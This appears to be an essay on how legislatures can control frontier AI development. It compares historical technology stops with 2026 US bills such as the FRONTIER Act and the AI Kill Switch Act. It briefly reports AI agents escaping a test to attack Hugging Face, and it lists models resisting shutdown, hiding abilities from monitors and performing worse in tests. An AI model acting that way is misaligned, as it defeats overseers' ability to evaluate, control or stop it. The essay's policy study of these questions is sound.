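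The committee's record suggests that a bias among members is hard to correct when one committee has sole authority over a subject. It doesn't prove that legislators become promoters of a technology by learning about it, because many of the members favoured nuclear power from the start.

### Votes that stopped a technology

In 1971 Congress stopped a large technology project by refusing to pay for it. Boeing was building two prototypes of a supersonic airliner, mostly with federal money. Opponents objected to the noise, the possible damage to the atmosphere and the expense. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, days after a similar vote in the House. Boeing was unwilling to build the aircraft with its own money and abandoned it, although Congress had not banned supersonic airliners. Britain and France continued developing Concorde, which began carrying passengers in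 1976.

In a referendum on 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, which publicly owned utilities had begun building in 1972. The vote was 50.5% against, a margin of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the reactor never ran. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had supported the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost, but he stayed, and his party won a larger majority the following May. The referendum is a good example of the unbundling that Besley and Coate described, since it let Austrians reject the reactor without rejecting the government.

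In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a three-month halt to the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. Harvard wanted a laboratory for this work, which joins genes from different organisms, and some scientists feared that it could create new diseases. The council later extended the halt, which lasted about seven months in total. A board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research proceed under federal safety guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council made this law in February 1977. The halt did not drive the field away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

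The council had moved from the second degree of control, stopping work already in progress, to the third, setting conditions before work begins. No accident had forced it to act, but scientists themselves had warned of the risks two years earlier, and the federal guidelines gave the residents a detailed standard to start from. A city reviewing an AI laboratory today would mostly find standards that the developers had written.

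### Why those cases were easier than AI

Public money mattered most for the airliner. The project needed a new grant each year, so legislators could end it by doing nothing. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so Congress can't stop a training run by refusing to fund it. It could still attach conditions to government contracts and tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would do this for energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring, though not for model safety.

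Austrians were also voting on something they could see, a reactor at a known site that could do no harm until someone switched it on. AI has visible sites too, including the data centres that people have voted on, but residents can't tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or streaming films.

Frontier AI does resemble the earlier cases in having few builders. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five companies that an early draft of the federal legislation would cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A regulator could station inspectors at all five. But a law that binds only American companies could have the same limit as the airliner vote, which stopped Boeing's airliner but not Concorde.

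AI differs most from these earlier cases in how quickly it is built. Austrians had six years to debate the Zwentendorf nuclear plant while it was being built, and Congress debated Boeing's supersonic airliner for most of a decade. A company can train an AI model in months and replace it within a year. Voters also gave up less in the earlier cases, since no Austrian household depended on Zwentendorf and no passenger had flown on Boeing's aircraft. By the time a legislature debates a particular AI model, many businesses may depend on it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

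A legislature can still control AI development in advance, but because of these differences it can't wait to judge each project separately. It has to write rules that apply automatically or give someone else the power to act quickly.

### What happens if nobody acts

Legal tools for early control differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. A licensing law forbids an activity until an official approves it, so a company must wait if the official is slow or unsure. American companies, for example, have needed a licence to run a nuclear reactor since 1954. Under an emergency power, a company may carry on until an official orders it to stop. Licensing therefore gives the public more protection when nobody understands the danger, but it can delay harmless products, and it gives established companies a reason to seek rules that newcomers can't meet.

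A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because it forces legislators to reconsider the law. It also moves the burden of winning a vote from those who want to end the law to those who want to keep it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the block (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

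A trigger clause makes a rule take effect when a specified event happens. For AI, the trigger could be a capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to another computer. Legislators can agree on such a rule before they know whether or when the capability will appear, and companies know about the rule in advance. An American example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which bans any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. When officials moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after studies in rats, consumers protested and Congress suspended the ban within months. Legislators could likewise suspend an AI trigger if it threatened a popular product.

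Capability triggers also need a reliable test. A developer might stop testing just short of the trigger, and a model might perform worse in a test than it does in use. The bills in Congress mostly use computing power or money to decide which companies they cover, because both are easier to measure.

### What the Supreme Court changed

For half a century, Congress often gave officials powers but kept the right to reverse their individual decisions. The attorney general, for instance, could cancel a deportation, but either chamber could overrule him by a simple vote. In 1975 the House did so in the case of Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't change anyone's legal rights by itself, and that both must pass a measure and send it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly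 200 laws with this kind of legislative veto.

If a Secretary of Commerce refused to stop a dangerous AI project, the new Congress could order a halt only by passing a law. To override a presidential veto, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat elected in November agreed, supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

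A sunset clause gives back some of what Congress lost, because either chamber can end a power by declining to renew it. However, refusing renewal ends the whole power, not just the decision that Congress dislikes. A sunset clause also doesn't help legislators who want an official to act.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, so an agency that tries to stretch an old law to cover AI is more likely to lose in court.

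Under the ruling, Congress can still delegate to an agency the power to define a term or write detailed standards, provided it does so clearly. Legislators who know little about AI needn't write the safety tests themselves, but they must anticipate which questions will need answers later.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. They had already proposed rules for frontier models in their June draft, before the disclosure. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some parts, the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill's rules the strongest yet at the federal level.

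The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as a developer gets bigger. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the bill, unlike California's SB 53, would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. A company that has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. These thresholds would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses.

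The biggest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. It would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The government would license these organisations but not the models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a requirement to undergo the assessment but none to pass it. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

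The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, which works as follows.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and suspends or restricts the training, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, five days remain before the order expires.
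3. In that time, the Secretary must make a full written finding to keep the restrictions in place. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.

A company that disobeys could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could spend up to ten years in prison. This second degree of control covers work inside the laboratory that most existing laws do not regulate.

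The bill would let the Secretary issue an order only for a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The Hugging Face attack apparently caused far less harm than that, so the Secretary would have had to find that a worse attack was impending before issuing an order. The bill doesn't define "impending", and after *Loper Bright* a judge could read the word more narrowly than the Secretary does.

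Officials would also have trouble keeping the bill up to date. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### The dispute over state laws

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. The block has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

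Supporters of the June House draft, which would preempt some state AI laws, want to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin called a "patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Opponents included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that states had protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled.

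The opponents' case is weaker against the July bill than against the draft, because the bill would replace the state frontier laws with stronger federal duties. The bill's wording may also leave room for stricter state rules. A state could argue that it remains free to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting. Companies would surely challenge the ban in court.

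But the clause has a serious flaw, because it would prevent states from adding audit or reporting duties even if the federal government stopped enforcing its own. Trahan's planned rewrite would remove this problem by overriding only weaker state laws, but she may lose the support of the bill's Republican author, Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that he had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She would then need other Republicans in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes state AI laws.

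### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Like the June draft, it shows that some legislators were working on loss of control before the year's best-known example became public.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems before any harm occurs. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after determining that an incident has occurred. This power is narrower than the one described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

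The Secretary could act before any damage occurs, because an incident includes a system resisting a shutdown, hiding an ability from its monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The last category is so broad that it could cover an agent booking the wrong flight, but any order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping a test that was still under way, so OpenAI could argue that the bill didn't apply, much as developers could under the EU's AI Act. The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others, so a developer that kept its models to itself would be exempt.

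The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act might conflict if Congress passed both as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders. Another law can create an exception only if it expressly mentions that section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. A developer could ask a court to cancel a Homeland Security shutdown on that ground. The government would have to argue that it was responding to a past incident, not a future risk.

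### A ban and two kinds of pause

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving them. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban.

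How much the bill would prohibit depends on the definition. Some people would say that today's best models already match human performance on a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to enter secure systems without permission. OpenAI's agents have shown that ability, so they might qualify if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all the criteria, the ban might not apply to any existing system.

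The status of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is a little uncertain. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office called it "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. According to Crowell & Moring, its sponsors introduced it in both chambers later that month.

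The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Any government delay would prolong the pause, so companies would have a reason to want the agency running soon. But the president would presumably choose the agency's leader, and a president who opposed the pause could appoint people to write weak rules quickly and end it.

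An earlier bill from Sanders avoids this risk. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress itself passes a law to protect the public from AI. Legislators would control when the halt ended, but a deadlocked Congress could leave it in place for years after everyone agreed that it had served its purpose.

| Bill | Introduced | What allows the strongest measure | Who decides |
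| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | The law itself, once passed | Congress imposes the pause, a new agency's rules end it |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | 25 March 2026 | The law itself, once passed | Congress imposes the halt and ends it |

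Any of these bills that has not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether Congress needs an AI committee

The June draft shows why some members want a committee for AI. Saxena reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

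The leaders of the new Congress have not committed themselves. In the House, some of Jeffries's incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him. Schumer had not stated a position, according to Lau and colleagues.

Congress could create either committee without the president. A House select committee needs only a majority of the House, which Democrats will have. A joint committee also needs the Senate, where opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold. But to match the atomic energy committee, a new committee would need the power to write bills and a statute obliging the executive to inform it. That statute would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

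The atomic energy committee's history gives the rival chairs a better argument against a single AI committee than protecting their own territory. If one committee controlled AI policy and its members grew close to the industry, critics would again have no other committee to turn to. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups, already worried about who will hold power, asked both leaders to give chairs only to members who refuse money from technology super PACs and support binding rules. A joint committee that could demand information but left bills to the existing committees would have some of the old committee's advantages with less risk of capture.

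### Whether delegated power is still control by Congress

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both let a member of the president's cabinet decide whether to stop a model. Congress arguably keeps control by writing the procedure for that decision. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, argues that legislators can't foresee every decision an agency will make, but can influence those decisions by choosing who takes part, who bears the burden of proof and who may go to court.

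By that standard, the FRONTIER Act favours leaving developers alone. A developer can demand a hearing, apply to have an order lifted and sue, but the emergency section gives nobody the right to demand that an order be issued. An assessor can refer a danger to the Secretary, who does not have to act on it. Courts generally won't compel action either, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges usually cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

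The clause making the Secretary's orders the only federal remedy adds to the problem. It protects companies from a president who might invent a danger to punish a critic, which is a reasonable aim. But if the Secretary refused to act on a real danger, no other federal official could step in on the same ground, and the government would have fewer options than before Congress created the emergency power.

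Legislators would have little influence over the people who use these powers. The Senate must confirm the Secretary of Commerce, but the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lets the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules without a Senate vote. The Secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of every emergency order within three days and a report on the use of the power twice a year. The bill also requires incident reports to go to the Under Secretary and interested state attorneys general, but it does not mention sending them to Congress. Legislators would learn of emergency orders but might not learn of incidents that led to no order.

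Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would in its published Senate version set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. One of its stated purposes is to give Congress "empirical data" for oversight. The data would help legislators judge whether an official had been right to do nothing, but would not let them reverse the decision.

The Atomic Energy Act's waiting period offers a stronger model. Courts still allow Congress to require officials to report a decision and wait before it takes effect, because Congress can then block the decision only by passing a new law. Congress could ask developers to notify a committee 30 days before starting their largest training runs. Few companies can afford such runs, so the committee could examine each run. It could not forbid a run, and 30 days is rarely long enough to pass a law. But before the run began, members could call the company's managers to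 testify and publicly ask the Secretary why there was no order.
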